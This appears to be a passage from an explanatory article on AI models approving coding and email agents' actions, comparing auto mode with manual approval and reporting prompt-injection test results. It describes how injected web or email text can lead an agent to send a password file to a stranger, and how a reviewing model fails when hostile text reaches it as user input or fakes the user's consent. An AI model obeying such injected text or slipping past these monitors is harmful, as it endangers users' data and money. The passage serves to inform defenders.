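A model doesn't get bored, and some products now let a model answer most approval prompts. Claude Code's version, called auto mode, has been the default for new sessions on several paid plans since August 2026, and Anthropic announced in October that most of its other Claude apps would follow. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review.

The tester study is the strongest evidence for auto mode over manual approval. The model's performance didn't decline during a session, and people caught only six dangerous commands that it missed. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is less convincing because people chose their own mode and another model graded the harm.

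Prompt injection is the harder case, because the text that misleads the agent may also mislead the approver. Anthropic's design tries to prevent this by showing the reviewing model the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. If text on a web page leads the agent to try to send a password file to a stranger, the reviewer sees the attempt but not the page.

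Trajectory Labs tested this for Anthropic with 72 attack scenarios, each run 10 times. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks without those checks. The reviewer's effect is clearer in Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, so its current figure may differ.

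The separation fails if an email agent's software passes incoming mail to the model as user input, because the reviewer then reads the same hostile text that the agent does, such as a line in a forwarded invoice. Anthropic found that when its reviewer missed a dangerous action, the reviewer had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. An attacker can easily write text that resembles such consent.

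Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. For Dana's agent, a model approver, like a risk score, should only add checks. Dana may still approve a bad request that the model refers to her. In Yan's experiment, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the users, who approved 46% of them. So when the model objects to a payment, the program should ask Dana for more than another tap, for instance by holding the money until she has called the supplier.
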